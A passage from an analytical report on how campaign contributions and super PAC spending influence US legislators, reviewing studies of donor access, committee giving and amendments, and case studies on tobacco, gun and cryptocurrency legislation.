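An analyst should also look for changes before any vote. A member who feels threatened may co-sponsor the industry's bill, stop criticising the industry at hearings or answer a group's questionnaire differently. Congress publishes the date each co-sponsor joined a bill, so an analyst can check whether several members joined just after a colleague lost an election or a super PAC announced its budget. Co-sponsorship may be more revealing than a vote because members choose it individually, while party leaders press them on important votes. Silence is harder to measure, but an analyst can count a member's hearing questions, public letters and press statements on the subject each year.

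These tests can give a rough range. Suppose 12 House members moved towards an industry between two similar votes, and the industry had spent money in five of their races. If four of the other seven held vulnerable seats and changed position soon after a colleague's defeat, four votes would be a reasonable estimate of the threat's effect, with a range of zero to seven. Even seven could be too low, because a threat may also keep members from turning against the industry, and those members wouldn't be among the 12.

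### What donors get before a vote

Most bills go to a committee, which can hold hearings, rewrite the text or do nothing. At this stage, a group may need to influence only a few people. It first needs access, meaning a chance to make its case to a member or a senior aide.

Kalla and Broockman tested whether being donors helps a group's members get meetings with House offices. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, was campaigning for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked 191 House offices to meet about a dozen of its local members. The representatives were all of the same party, and none had yet co-sponsored the bill. All the members the group planned to send had donated to political campaigns, but it told only some of the offices that they were donors.

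The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three with similar politics and districts, and randomly chose one from each set to receive an email about "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email, but about "local constituents". Because the assignment was random, the donors' politics can't explain a difference in the response.

| Most senior person offered | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
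|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Being a donor hardly changed the chance of getting a meeting, but it greatly changed who attended. The second row corresponds to eight of the 64 offices that were told about donors and three of the 127 that were not. If the donor label had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap for meetings with the member in person is less certain, since chance alone would produce one that large 7% of the time.

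The emails did not say that the attendees had given to the representative concerned. The offices may have hoped for future gifts, or wanted to stop the donors from supporting an opponent, which would be a mild form of the threat in Chamon and Kaplan's model. They may have assumed that the donors had already given to their member, or that a group with donors cared more about the bill. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

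The study also can't show that the meetings changed anyone's position. Only nine representatives co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion in each group, and the bill never came to a vote. Several of the co-sponsors' offices had never replied to the request. With so few co-sponsors, the study could easily have missed an effect of access.

Access alone is of little use to a group, as *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* points out, but it gives the group a chance to influence how legislators draft and amend bills. If donors value that chance, they should give more to the legislators who control it. Fouirnaies and Hall (2016), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, tested this on committee assignments in all 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014. They compared the change in an industry's contributions to legislators who joined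 the committee that oversees it with the change for colleagues who did not join.

Joining a committee raised a legislator's contributions from the industry it oversees by roughly 25%. Insurance contributions rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level, while contributions from defence, which states hardly regulate, did not clearly change. Donors from unrelated industries mostly gave no more than before. Joining the committee that sets the rules for debating bills also raised contributions from interest groups as a whole by at least 25%, but joining the main budget committees made little difference.

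Gaining the power to choose committee members raised interest-group contributions to leaders by about 50%, after allowing for leaders' other powers. The best evidence would come from leaders who kept the same post while the rules gave them that power or took it away. Fouirnaies and Hall found only 17 such cases. The results from those cases pointed in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

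*Money in Exile* (Powell and Grimmer 2014) studies members of Congress who lost committee seats against their will. When a party loses many seats in an election, it also loses places on committees, and some of its members have to leave. Business PACs from the industries that the committee regulates then gave those members less and moved their money to the committee's new members from the other party. Partisan groups gave the displaced members more, apparently to help them win re-election.

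These studies show what donors think is worth paying for, but not that donors got it. Fouirnaies and Hall suggest that the value of access is hard to see in votes, but donors could also be mistaken, or could give because they fear being ignored if their competitors give. Most companies also seem to expect little from giving, since roughly 95% of publicly traded US companies have never contributed to a political campaign, according to the published version of *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*.

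### Effort and amendments

In *Buying Time*, Hall and Wayman (1990) studied whether money affected how hard members worked on bills, rather than how they voted. Their statistical model linked contributions from interested groups to greater participation in the work of three House committees. Members who already agree with an industry have many other things to do, so money may persuade them to spend time on its bill. Donors may also have given to members who were going to be active anyway, which would explain some of the link.

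Hall and Deardorff (2006) make a similar argument about lobbying, which they describe as a subsidy of policy information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share the group's goals. For example, a lobbyist might draft an amendment that a sympathetic member supports but has no staff time to write. The member's views haven't changed, but she can now offer the amendment. Giving to sympathetic legislators may therefore affect the law even when it doesn't change anyone's vote.

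In *Money and Internal Influence in Congress*, Powell finds that members' fundraising helps them rise to party and committee leadership and win colleagues' votes for their own priorities. An industry that helps a friendly member raise money could therefore gain an ally as committee chair years later.

The political scientist Amy McKay compared the requests that lobbyists sent to the Senate Finance Committee about the 2009 health care bill with the amendments that its members then proposed. Senators were more likely to propose amendments that matched a group's request if its lobbyists had contributed to them or raised money for them. Her measure is more specific than a vote because it connects a particular request with particular text. But a senator may propose a requested amendment because she agrees with it, and many proposed amendments never become law.

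Mallinson (2014), in *Upstream influence*, compared votes on amendments with votes on final bills when Pennsylvania introduced a fee on natural gas wells. Legislators who had received more industry money were more likely to vote the industry's way on amendments. On the final bills, almost all Republicans voted for the fee and almost all Democrats against it, and only party, ideology and length of service made a clear difference. Mallinson argues that members have more freedom on amendments, so money can influence the content of a bill even when it can't stop the bill.

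The study doesn't rule out friendly giving, since the industry may have given most to members who already opposed a tougher fee. It also counts only the industry's money, although environmental groups gave very little. Even so, a researcher who looked only at the final votes would have found no link with money.

### What roll calls leave out

Roll-call studies cover only the bills that leaders put to a vote, so they can miss an industry's largest successes. Suppose an industry opposes ten bills. Its money helps persuade committee chairs to drop six, and its lobbyists get audits and fines removed from three more. Those three pass easily because the industry no longer objects, and the tenth passes because it is too popular to stop. Funded and unfunded members would vote much the same way on these four bills, so a researcher would find no effect, although the industry got what it wanted on nine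 of the ten.

Influence is also harder to find because the bills that reach a vote are unusual. Votes that split a party are the best for measuring influence, and leaders have good reason to keep bills that would divide their party from reaching the floor.

A null result on roll calls is therefore good evidence that money did not change those votes, but only weak evidence that it had no effect on the law. A bill that never reaches a vote isn't proof of influence, though. Leaders may have had other priorities for the floor, as may have happened with the AI bills that stalled in 2026. Committee chairs may also dislike a bill for reasons unrelated to donors, and most members will let a bill die if their voters don't care about it.

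A majority that strongly wants a vote can also force one. In the House, 218 members can sign a petition to force a bill out of committee. Fouirnaies and Hall note that a majority could, in principle, always overrule the people who control legislative procedure. Legislatures have too little time to do this often, though, so leaders keep some discretion. Money should therefore have the most effect on bills that a majority would support but wouldn't fight for, and much less on prominent bills, where blocking a vote would itself attract attention.

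To measure this kind of influence, a researcher has to start from all the bills that members introduced and record how far each one got. Comparing the bills an industry opposed with the rest can give the wrong answer, because lobbyists don't waste effort on bills that have no chance. Opposed bills may therefore reach a vote more often than ignored ones, even if the opposition stops some of them. It is better to follow the same bill when members reintroduce it under a new committee chair. If the bill stalls under a chair the industry supports and advances under one it doesn't, with the same party in control, the industry's support for the chair becomes a more likely explanation, though a few such cases can't settle the question.

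For bills that pass in a weaker form, the researcher can compare the original text with the final version and check each change against the industry's written requests. Suppose an industry that spends heavily on elections gets 12 of its 20 requests, while a similar industry that spends nothing on elections gets 8 of 20. The researcher could reasonably attribute at most the four additional requests to election spending, since the first industry probably also employs more lobbyists.

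## Checking the estimates against tobacco and guns

Researchers have studied votes on tobacco and guns for decades, and interest groups won some famous fights and lost others. If money typically changes two to nine House votes on a contested bill, studies of these votes should find effects of about that size. Comparing the wins with the losses should also help explain why money sometimes matters more.

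### Two answers on tobacco

Two studies published in 2004 reached different conclusions about how much the tobacco industry's contributions influenced Congress. *Where there's smoke there's money* (Luke and Krauss, 2004) compared the votes of 527 members on 49 tobacco-related bills between 1997 and 2000 with what each member had received from 17 tobacco PACs between 1993 and 2000. The contributions totaled $6.8 million. Members who received more voted the industry's way more often, even after controlling for party, home state and the amount of tobacco farming in the state. Each $10,000 was associated with a 9.8% higher likelihood of a pro-industry vote among Democrats and a 3.5% higher likelihood among Republicans.

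Even taken at face value, these effects are small compared with the gap between the parties. Republicans voted the industry's way 73% of the time and Democrats 23%. If the estimates are in percentage points, the average Senate Republican's $22,004 added about 8 points and the average Senate Democrat's $6,057 about 6, so the money explains very little of the 50-point gap.

*Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000* (Wright 2004) separates votes on farm issues from votes on commercial ones, such as cigarette taxes and regulation. Contributions showed some influence on the farm votes but only a sporadic, limited effect on the commercial ones. Members' general views on business and regulation explained the industry's success better than either its money or the members from tobacco-growing areas, who were usually too few to protect even growers' price supports.

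Wright's result is more credible, mainly because it accounts for ideology. Two Republicans from the same state can disagree about regulation, and the industry would give more to the one who dislikes regulation. Luke and Krauss's controls would miss that difference. Their larger estimate for Democrats may have the same cause, since a Democrat who attracted tobacco money was probably more conservative than most Democrats. Luke and Krauss's totals also include contributions that arrived after some of the votes.

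Luke and Krauss's estimate may still be partly right, because controlling for ideology will hide part of the money's effect if years of business money make a member more hostile to regulation in general. The true effect of tobacco contributions was probably above zero, but well below their estimate.

### Tobacco money in the states

Monardi and Glantz (1998), in *Are tobacco industry campaign contributions influencing state legislative behavior?*, compared the tobacco industry contributions state legislators received with scores for their positions on tobacco control. The scores came from a survey of people who worked on tobacco issues in each state. Legislators who received more money had more pro-industry scores, even after the researchers controlled for party, majority status and leadership posts. In California, the link also held when they controlled for voters' attitudes.

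Monardi and Glantz tried to account for friendly giving with simultaneous equations, which jointly estimate how money affects positions and how positions attract money. But Roscoe and Jenkins surveyed contribution studies and found that using this method made no significant difference to whether a study reported an effect. According to Jenkins, controlling for ideology was the only method that worked. The people who supplied the scores may also have known which legislators took tobacco money and judged them more harshly. In Ohio, tobacco contributions had no statistically significant relationship with legislators' behaviour.

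The industry also changed its strategy in California. It used to favour whichever party held power, as a donor seeking access would. But in 1997–1998 it gave 81% of its contributions to Republicans, although Democrats controlled both chambers, according to *Turning the Tide*. Contributions made this way are more likely to go to legislators who already agree with the industry, so a simple comparison of contributions and votes from these years is weaker evidence of influence.

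*Cannabis industry campaign expenditures in Colorado, 2005–2021* gets the timing right by counting only donations that legislators received before the session studied. In the 2017–2018 session, each $10,000 in donations was associated with a rise of 0.457 points on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures agreement with the industry's lobbying group. For donations from consultants with cannabis clients, the rise was 1.432 points, or 72% of the scale. An effect that large is hard to believe. Consultants probably knew which legislators were already friendly, and donors can choose legislators for their known views even when they give before a vote.

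### How the 1998 tobacco bill failed

The tobacco industry's best-known victory in Congress depended more on advertising than on contributions. In 1998 Senator John McCain, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would have raised cigarette prices by $1.10 a pack and cost the manufacturers about $516 billion over 25 years. A committee approved it 19 to 1. On 17 June the Senate voted 57 to 42 to end debate, three votes short of the 60 needed. California Healthline's *Parliamentary Move Finally Kills Senate Bill* reported that only two Democrats voted no, both from tobacco states.

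The industry had spent $40 million on advertisements against the bill, almost three times what health insurers had spent on their campaign against President Clinton's health plan. The advertisements ran in 30 to 50 television markets, including some in states where the industry feared senators were leaning towards the bill. By comparison, it had given $5.6 million in contributions so far in that election cycle, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tobacco Lobbying Costs $81,000 Per Member of Congress*.

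These advertisements were about a bill rather than a candidate, so they were closer to lobbying than to outside spending. But on the day of the vote, Mitch McConnell, who chaired the Senate Republicans' campaign committee, told a closed meeting of Republican senators that the industry would run advertisements in the coming election supporting those who voted to kill the bill. The Wall Street Journal reported this, and the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, an anti-smoking group, attached the article to a complaint to the FEC. An industry spokesman said the companies had made no final decision about helping particular candidates.

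Few cases offer such direct evidence of an industry promising election spending in return for votes, but it is harder to show that the promise changed any votes. McConnell also argued that defending tobacco would help Republicans in close races in states such as North Carolina and Kentucky, and party strategists thought conservatives were more likely to vote that autumn than parents worried about smoking. Republican senators had also seen a poll showing that voters opposed the bill by 57% to 34%, but the industry had paid for part of that poll, and the questions put the bill in a bad light. After the vote, a Wall Street Journal and NBC News poll found that 56% of Americans thought the Senate should have passed the bill and 39% did not. The industry may therefore have influenced senators' beliefs about public opinion more than public opinion itself.

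Comparing senators' tobacco contributions with their votes adds little evidence that the money changed votes. *Tobacco Industry Contributed $32 Million Since 1995 to Thwart Public Health Policy*, from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, reports that the senators who blocked the bill had received nearly four times as much tobacco money on average as its supporters. Giving to senators who already sided with the industry would produce the same gap, and several senators who had received more than $30,000 supported the bill anyway.

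The 57 votes to end debate probably overstate support for the bill, so the industry may have had more than three votes to spare. Immediately afterwards, the Senate voted 53 to 46 on a budget objection that sent the bill back to committee. At least 11 senators who had voted to end debate must then have voted against the bill. Some may have seen no point in prolonging a lost cause, while others may have wanted a vote against the industry on their record without the bill becoming law.

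### Why Congress regulated tobacco in 2009

Eleven years later, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. The Senate passed the bill 79 to 17 (Voteview, *Key Vote 111th Congress > Senate > Vote 207*, 2009). In the final House vote, 237 Democrats and 70 Republicans voted for it, and 7 Democrats and 90 Republicans voted against it (The Washington Times, 2009).

Political changes and a split in the industry had weakened the opposition. George W. Bush, whose White House had threatened to veto such a bill, had left office, and the 2008 elections had given Democrats larger majorities. Philip Morris, the largest company, supported the bill, while its competitors opposed it and suggested that it would lock in Philip Morris's market share, according to MPR News' *Senate votes to allow FDA to regulate tobacco* (2009). The law was also less costly for the companies than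 McCain's bill because it had no similar price rise.

Nobody can tell how much each change mattered. Because the industry was split, adding up all tobacco contributions would combine money from the bill's largest corporate supporter with money from its opponents, so any link between that total and members' votes would mean very little.

The opponents lost in 2009, but they had won a valuable delay of several years. The industry later gained a shorter delay in California, where the legislature banned most flavoured tobacco products in 2020. According to *Reframing the banning of flavored tobacco in unprecedented times*, opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum. This put the ban on hold until November 2022, when about 63% of voters upheld it. A study of final votes alone would count both fights as defeats for the industry.

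### Gun money and the 1986 votes

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights group, has spent money on politics for decades, but it also has millions of members. The NRA had wanted for years to loosen the main federal gun law, the Gun Control Act of 1968, and in April 1986 the House voted 292 to 130 to do so.

Langbein and Lotwis studied these votes in *The Political Efficacy of Lobbying and Money* (1990), controlling for members' party, ideology, districts and, as far as they could, earlier positions on guns. NRA contributions still had a significant effect, as did letters and lobbying from Handgun Control, the main opposing group. Jenkins includes the study in the minority that found a link between money and votes after controlling for party and ideology.

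The NRA gave mainly to members who already supported it, and the money seems to have made them more firmly pro-gun. Police organisations, which opposed the bill, lobbied members on both sides and persuaded some gun-rights supporters to moderate their position. If so, the NRA's contributions did more to strengthen existing support than to win new support, and lobbying was better at changing the other side's minds.

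McGarrity and Sutter, in *A Test of the Structure of PAC Contracts*, asked whether groups pay for each vote when it happens or build up support over years. They included contributions from the current election cycle and the five before it, and found that NRA money from the three most recent cycles was linked to votes on gun control in the 1980s. The NRA also gave in years when the House held no vote on guns, and in 1986 it gave more to first-term members, who had the least influence to offer in return. McGarrity and Sutter conclude that the NRA bought votes through contributions spread over several election cycles.

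Giving to friends could produce the same pattern. A group that supports its friends every two years will have given the most to its most reliable allies, so three cycles of money may simply measure loyalty better than one. McGarrity and Sutter answer that the NRA did not focus its money on the supporters most in danger of losing, and that almost 60 members changed position between 1986 and 1988. But the NRA's side won 292 votes on the 1986 bill and only 228 in September 1988, when the House removed a seven-day waiting period for handgun purchases from another bill. The two votes were on different questions, but the drop suggests that many of the members who switched moved away from the group.

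### What gun money predicts within a party

Simple comparisons show a strong link between NRA money and votes, but the same link would appear if the NRA gave only to senators who already agreed with it and never changed a vote. Of the 34 senators who sided with the NRA on four key votes, 32 had received its money, compared with 2 of the 38 who opposed it on all four, according to CBS News' *In Gun Lobby's Pocket*.

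The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Gun Money Predicts Congressional Voting Better Than Party Alone* (2022) applied a narrower version of Lalisse's earlier method to 14 gun votes, seven in each chamber. It used contributions from 22 gun-related PACs between 2008 and 2020 to predict the votes of members left out of the model's training data. Using the contributions improved accuracy over a party-line prediction by 1.7 percentage points in the House and 3.5 points in the Senate, or about seven and three votes per roll call.

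The estimate of seven votes falls within the earlier range of two to nine for the House, but it measures how money predicts votes rather than how money changes them. Part of it must reflect giving to legislators who already agreed with the donors, and some of the money came after the votes. Money therefore probably changed fewer than seven votes within the parties. The estimate would also miss any influence on a whole party's position, which the Institute considers an important part of the NRA's power.

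Most of the useful information is about Democrats, because only 11 Republicans in the data, or 2%, had received nothing from the NRA. Whether a Republican took NRA money therefore can't explain why some of them voted differently. Democrats who had taken any NRA money were about four times as likely to cast a pro-gun vote as those who had taken none, and those who had taken at least $10,000 were ten times as likely. Many of these recipients probably represented places with many gun owners, which would explain both the money and the votes.

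### Members, letters and grades

NRA-ILA (2017), the NRA's lobbying arm, argued that the group does not influence policy through donations to lawmakers, and quoted a count of $4.23 million in donations since 1998. That is a small sum for two decades, but it leaves out the larger amounts the NRA spent on its own advertising. Common Cause (2022), which campaigns for limits on political money, blamed the lack of new gun laws on the power of moneyed interests, including the gun lobby. Both organisations have an interest in the explanation they give, but other evidence supports the NRA's more.

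In 1986, the NRA used its members to press a congressman who supported its bill. Jim Cooper, a Democrat from Tennessee, had refused to help force the bill out of an unfriendly committee. The NRA had given him nearly the legal limit of $10,000 for the 1984 election. It wrote to all its members in his district, calling the refusal "basically anti-gun", and angry phone calls followed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Victory Spotlights Power, Strategy of NRA Lobbyists*. A House aide told the newspaper that letters from NRA members were usually handwritten, unlike the computer-generated mail from other groups.

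William Hughes, who led the opposition to the bill, reported that at least 15 colleagues had apologised in advance for voting for it. One said that the police would forget a vote against them but the NRA would not. If a threat changed 15 votes, that would be a large effect, larger than the earlier estimate for conversion. But Hughes had an obvious reason to blame fear for the defeat, and some colleagues may have found fear an easier excuse than disagreement. The bill passed by 162 votes, so those 15 members did not decide the result.

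The NRA also gives candidates letter grades, a nearly free way to guide its members' votes. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues in *Firepower* (2021) that the group's influence comes mainly from decades of building a shared identity among gun owners, which makes them unusually willing to act when it asks. This explains why a member of Congress might fear the group without caring much about its contributions.

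The NRA's money and membership both seem to matter in Senate votes on gun control, but the data can't fully separate their effects. *Gun Lobbies and Gun Control* (1999) analysed votes on the Brady Bill, which required background checks on handgun buyers, and on the assault weapons ban. It linked both the NRA's share of campaign contributions and its membership to how senators voted. States with many NRA members also tend to have many other voters who oppose gun control, so the membership result may partly reflect public opinion.

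### The elections of 1994 and 1996

The NRA's reputation for defeating its enemies comes largely from 1994, when Democrats lost control of the House a few months after Congress banned many assault weapons. The group targeted 24 races for Congress and governor and claimed 19 wins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservative Interest Groups Savor Wins* (1994). President Clinton said afterwards that 20 members had lost their seats because of the ban.

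Kenny, McBurnett and Bordua (2004), in *The Impact of Political Interests in the 1994 and 1996 Congressional Elections*, estimated how NRA endorsements affected the vote in contested House races. In 1994 an endorsement clearly helped Republican challengers, helped Republican incumbents somewhat and helped Democrats much less. A large NRA membership in a district also helped Republican challengers the most and did not help Democrats. In 1996 the effects were much smaller for everyone. The researchers concluded that the NRA could strengthen a national swing to its favoured party but could not reduce a swing against it.

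In *The Myth Of NRA Dominance Part III*, an article for the liberal outlet ThinkProgress, Waldman estimates that the NRA's endorsement gave Republican challengers about two percentage points in 1994. A two-point shift from one candidate to the other changes the margin by four points. Twelve Republican challengers won by four points or less, and the NRA had endorsed nine of them. Even if its endorsement decided all nine races, Republicans would still have gained 45 seats and won the House.

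If each of the nine winners was 80 percentage points more likely than the defeated Democrat to vote the NRA's way, their seats were worth about seven House votes on a gun bill. This is an upper limit for an unusually good year, and it includes the effect of the NRA's endorsements and members as well as its money. Waldman found that only four of the NRA's 1,038 House endorsements from 2004 to 2010 could have changed the result.

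*Economists probe question of NRA electoral power* (Hardy, 2007) reports that a follow-up by Kenny and colleagues linked every 10,000 NRA members in a district to a 5% gain for the endorsed candidate in 1994. That gain seems much larger than two points, but districts with many NRA members were probably also moving towards Republicans that year for other reasons.

Win rates are misleading here too. In 1994 the NRA backed 67 candidates and only two lost, according to The Washington Spectator. In 2012 it spent $19.3 million, more than four times what it spent in 1994, and won 50.7% of the races it funded. The difference is probably because Republicans did much better in 1994 than in 2012.

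The belief that the NRA had decided the 1994 election still affected Congress, and Democrats mostly avoided gun control for years afterwards. The effect of a threat depends on what members think a group can do, so the NRA could gain from an exaggerated reputation.

### Bloomberg's money in Illinois

Gun-control supporters had little election money of their own for most of this period. That began to change when Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, set up the super PAC Independence USA. Its best-known success came in February 2013 in a special Democratic primary for Illinois's 2nd district, which covers part of Chicago and its southern suburbs. The super PAC spent more than $2 million, mostly on advertisements attacking Debbie Halvorson, a former House member whom the NRA had rated A. Robin Kelly, who favoured stricter gun laws, won with about 52% of the vote to Halvorson's 25%.

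People often cite the race as proof that money can win a primary for a single issue, but the conditions for that were close to ideal. Turnout was low, the candidates belonged to the same party, and no group spent anything comparable for Halvorson. The district had suffered badly from gun violence, so the advertisements addressed an issue that many Democratic voters cared about. Kelly was also very likely to win the general election because the district was so Democratic.

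But the 27-point margin makes it uncertain whether the money decided the race. To change the winner, the advertising would have had to move about 14% of voters from Halvorson to Kelly, far more than the few points that seem plausible for most campaigns. Kelly also gained when another candidate, Toi Hutchinson, withdrew and endorsed her. The money may have made the contest about guns and so influenced who stayed in it, but we can't tell from the vote share alone.

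If the super PAC decided the race, its spending could have changed nearly one full House vote on each gun bill, because Kelly and Halvorson differed on gun control much more than two Democrats would on most issues. One vote was still not enough to pass a gun bill, and the Senate was the larger obstacle.

### Two gun votes in the Senate

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for an amendment that would have extended background checks to more gun sales, short of the 60 votes it needed. Its sponsors, the Democrat Joe Manchin and the Republican Pat Toomey, both had A grades from the NRA, which opposed the amendment, so their past support for the group did not predict their votes.

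Only four of the 45 Republicans voted yes. Four Democrats opposed the amendment, and all represented states with many gun owners: Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, also voted no, but only to keep the right to bring the amendment back. Party and local opinion could explain these votes at least as well as money.

The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of June 2022 is a better test because it split Republican senators. Congress passed it weeks after mass shootings in Buffalo and in Uvalde, Texas. The act strengthened checks on gun buyers under 21 and paid for state crisis programmes, and the NRA opposed it. The Senate vote was 65 to 33, with 15 of the 50 Republicans in favour.

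Past NRA spending was a poor guide to which Republicans opposed the act. Richard Burr, Roy Blunt and Thom Tillis had each benefited from several million dollars of the group's outside spending, and all three voted yes. This is probably because the NRA, like other groups, spent heavily in close races, where senators also had more moderate voters to answer to. A simple comparison of spending and votes could therefore suggest that NRA money made senators more willing to support gun control.

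The election calendar was a better guide.

| Senate Republicans in June 2022 | Voted for the act |
|---|---|
| Seeking re-election that year | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Not facing voters until 2024 or 2026 | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Leaving the Senate | 4 of 6 (67%) |

We would expect this pattern if senators feared punishment at the next election. But with such small groups, two or three votes would change the pattern, and the table can't separate fear of the NRA from fear of ordinary conservative voters. The risk was real for Chris Jacobs, a Republican House member from New York, who endorsed a ban on assault weapons that spring, lost the support of local party leaders and gave up running for re-election. The Institute for New Economic Thinking blames the NRA's hold on the party, but party leaders may also have been responding to their own voters.

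### What makes money matter more

Money seems to matter most when few voters are paying attention. Wright found that it influenced tobacco farm votes but had little effect on votes on cigarette taxes and regulation, which the public could follow more easily. The sugar votes fit the same pattern. The 1998 tobacco bill was very prominent, and the industry had to spend $40 million to change how it looked to senators, rather than relying on contributions.

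Public attention has a different effect when a group has organised voters. The NRA did well on some very visible votes because the people watching most closely were often its own members. When the public notices an issue, a group with money but no members has to persuade voters through advertising or hope that they care more about something else. The shootings in 2022 raised attention so much that legislators also found it harder to ignore voters outside the NRA's membership.

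Party alignment limits how many votes money can change. In 1986 many Democrats supported gun rights, so a group might hope to win over members of either party. In the later votes that the Institute for New Economic Thinking studied, knowing only a member's party was enough to predict about 93% of votes correctly. By then the NRA had less to gain from converting individual members and depended more on Republican victories, which it could barely affect. Tobacco companies also came to depend on Republicans in the late 1990s, and they lost when Democrats took control.

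Spending by the other side also matters. Anti-smoking groups could not match the tobacco industry's advertising in 1998, but in 2009 the industry's largest company supported them. Gun-control groups spent almost nothing until the 2014 election cycle, when former House member Gabby Giffords, who had survived a shooting, founded a group to counter the NRA. The 2022 gun act passed after those groups had grown, but also after two massacres, so their spending can't fully explain its passage.

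Jenkins adds that scholars expect money to have more influence when an election is near, when the member has faced a close race and when the member is ideologically moderate. The 1998 vote came less than five months before an election. But few of the cases differ in only one condition, so they can't show how much each condition matters. Between 1998 and 2009, for example, the party in power, the industry's position and the content of the bill all changed.

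The tobacco studies also provide little evidence of how large an effect super PACs might have. They measure direct contributions, which averaged about $13,000 per member over eight years, while the industry's largest campaign consisted of advertisements about a bill. The NRA did spend millions on independent expenditures, but it also used grades, letters and a large membership. A super PAC with hundreds of millions of dollars but few committed voters does not closely resemble either the tobacco industry or the NRA.

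## Checking the estimates against cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency is a closer test of super PAC money than tobacco or guns. The industry spends mostly through super PACs and relies far more on money than on organised voters. Congress also voted on similar cryptocurrency bills before and after most of the industry's first large election campaign, in 2024, so an analyst can see how much support changed.

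### Where Fairshake spent in 2024

Fairshake is a network of three super PACs. Protect Progress supports Democrats, Defend American Jobs supports Republicans, and the third is also called Fairshake. Their largest donors are the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also funds Leading the Future. The industry spent $130 million on the 2024 elections, according to *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026).

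More than half of that went to four Senate races. Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, reports that the network spent $40.1 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and about $20 million to help two Democrats, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan. It also spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic House member running in California's Senate primary. Fairshake got the result it wanted in all four races.

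The network's spending on House races was much smaller. It spent $2.1 million against Jamaal Bowman in New York and $1.4 million against Cori Bush in Missouri, both left-wing Democrats who lost primaries in safe Democratic seats. It also spent about $500,000 to help Mark Messmer win a Republican primary in Indiana.

Porter had taken no real position on cryptocurrency, so Porter was an odd target for a group that only wanted to change votes on it. One industry advocate told Mueller that Fairshake stretched its money by spending overwhelming amounts in a few races, to build "this kind of mystique" that would stop politicians from crossing it. This resembles the strategy in Chamon and Kaplan's model, in which a group gains most from spending that it threatens but never has to make.

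The $10 million spent against Porter probably didn't decide the primary. California sends the top two candidates to the general election whatever their party, and Porter finished third with about 15% of the vote, behind two candidates with about 32% each. To keep her out of the general election, the advertisements would have had to lower her share by about 16 points, far more than campaigns usually achieve. But many other politicians believed the money was decisive, and that belief is enough to make the threat of such spending work.

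It is harder to tell whether Fairshake's money decided the Ohio race. Moreno won by about 206,000 votes, or 3.6 points, while Donald Trump carried the state by 11. To change the winner, Fairshake's $40 million in advertising would have had to move about 103,000 people from Brown to Moreno, at about $390 each. At the earlier estimate from House races, roughly $600 a vote, it would have moved about 67,000. That estimate is probably too high, so the money may have decided the seat, though other groups were also advertising for Moreno. Senator Tim Scott, who now chairs the Banking Committee, credited the industry with putting Moreno in the Senate, but these figures don't establish that.

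Brown would have lost the chairmanship of the Banking Committee even if he had been reelected, because Republicans won 53 Senate seats that year and would have taken the committee with 52. His defeat therefore removed less of an obstacle to cryptocurrency bills than it seemed to.

Fairshake later claimed to have won 91% of its 2024 races. Many of those candidates were favourites anyway, and some had other help. Of the 65 races Fairshake's super PACs entered, 61 also drew money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, its super PAC or its employees. AIPAC's super PAC spent $9.9 million against Bowman and $5.2 million against Bush, several times what Fairshake spent, and began spending at least a month earlier.

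Two people with direct knowledge of Fairshake's discussions told Mueller that it often followed AIPAC's lead, which a Fairshake spokesman denied. The overlap in their races doesn't show this by itself, because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates that year, when voters filled about 470 seats in Congress. If each endorsement was in a different race, AIPAC would have endorsed a candidate in about 50 of Fairshake's 65 races by chance. The overlap still makes it hard to credit either group with a particular win.

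Fairshake has a better claim to have decided the outcome where it spent earlier and far more than AIPAC, as it did in close House races in Arizona, Texas and Washington. Yassamin Ansari, whom Fairshake supported, won a Democratic primary for a safe seat in Phoenix by 39 votes, so almost any help could have decided the race. It is unknown how her opponent would have voted on cryptocurrency.

### Three bills and seven votes

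The House voted first on the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act (FIT21), in May 2024. It would have divided oversight of cryptocurrency between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The industry wanted the CFTC to have the larger role. FIT21 never became law, but the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act) took up the same idea in 2025. President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which deals only with stablecoins, on 18 July 2025.

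The table counts the two independent senators who sit with the Democrats as Democrats.

| Vote | Date | Result | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT21, House | 22 May 2024 | 279–136, passed | 71 | 208 |
| GENIUS, Senate, first attempt to open debate | 8 May 2025 | 48–49, failed (60 needed) | 0 | 48 |
| GENIUS, Senate, second attempt | 19 May 2025 | 66–32, succeeded | 16 | 50 |
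| GENIUS, Senate, final passage | 17 June 2025 | 68–30, passed | 18 | 50 |
| GENIUS, House | 17 July 2025 | 308–122, passed | 102 | 206 |
| CLARITY, House | 17 July 2025 | 294–134, passed | 78 | 216 |
| CLARITY, Senate, attempt to open debate | 15 September 2026 | 49–50, failed (60 needed) | 0 | 49 |

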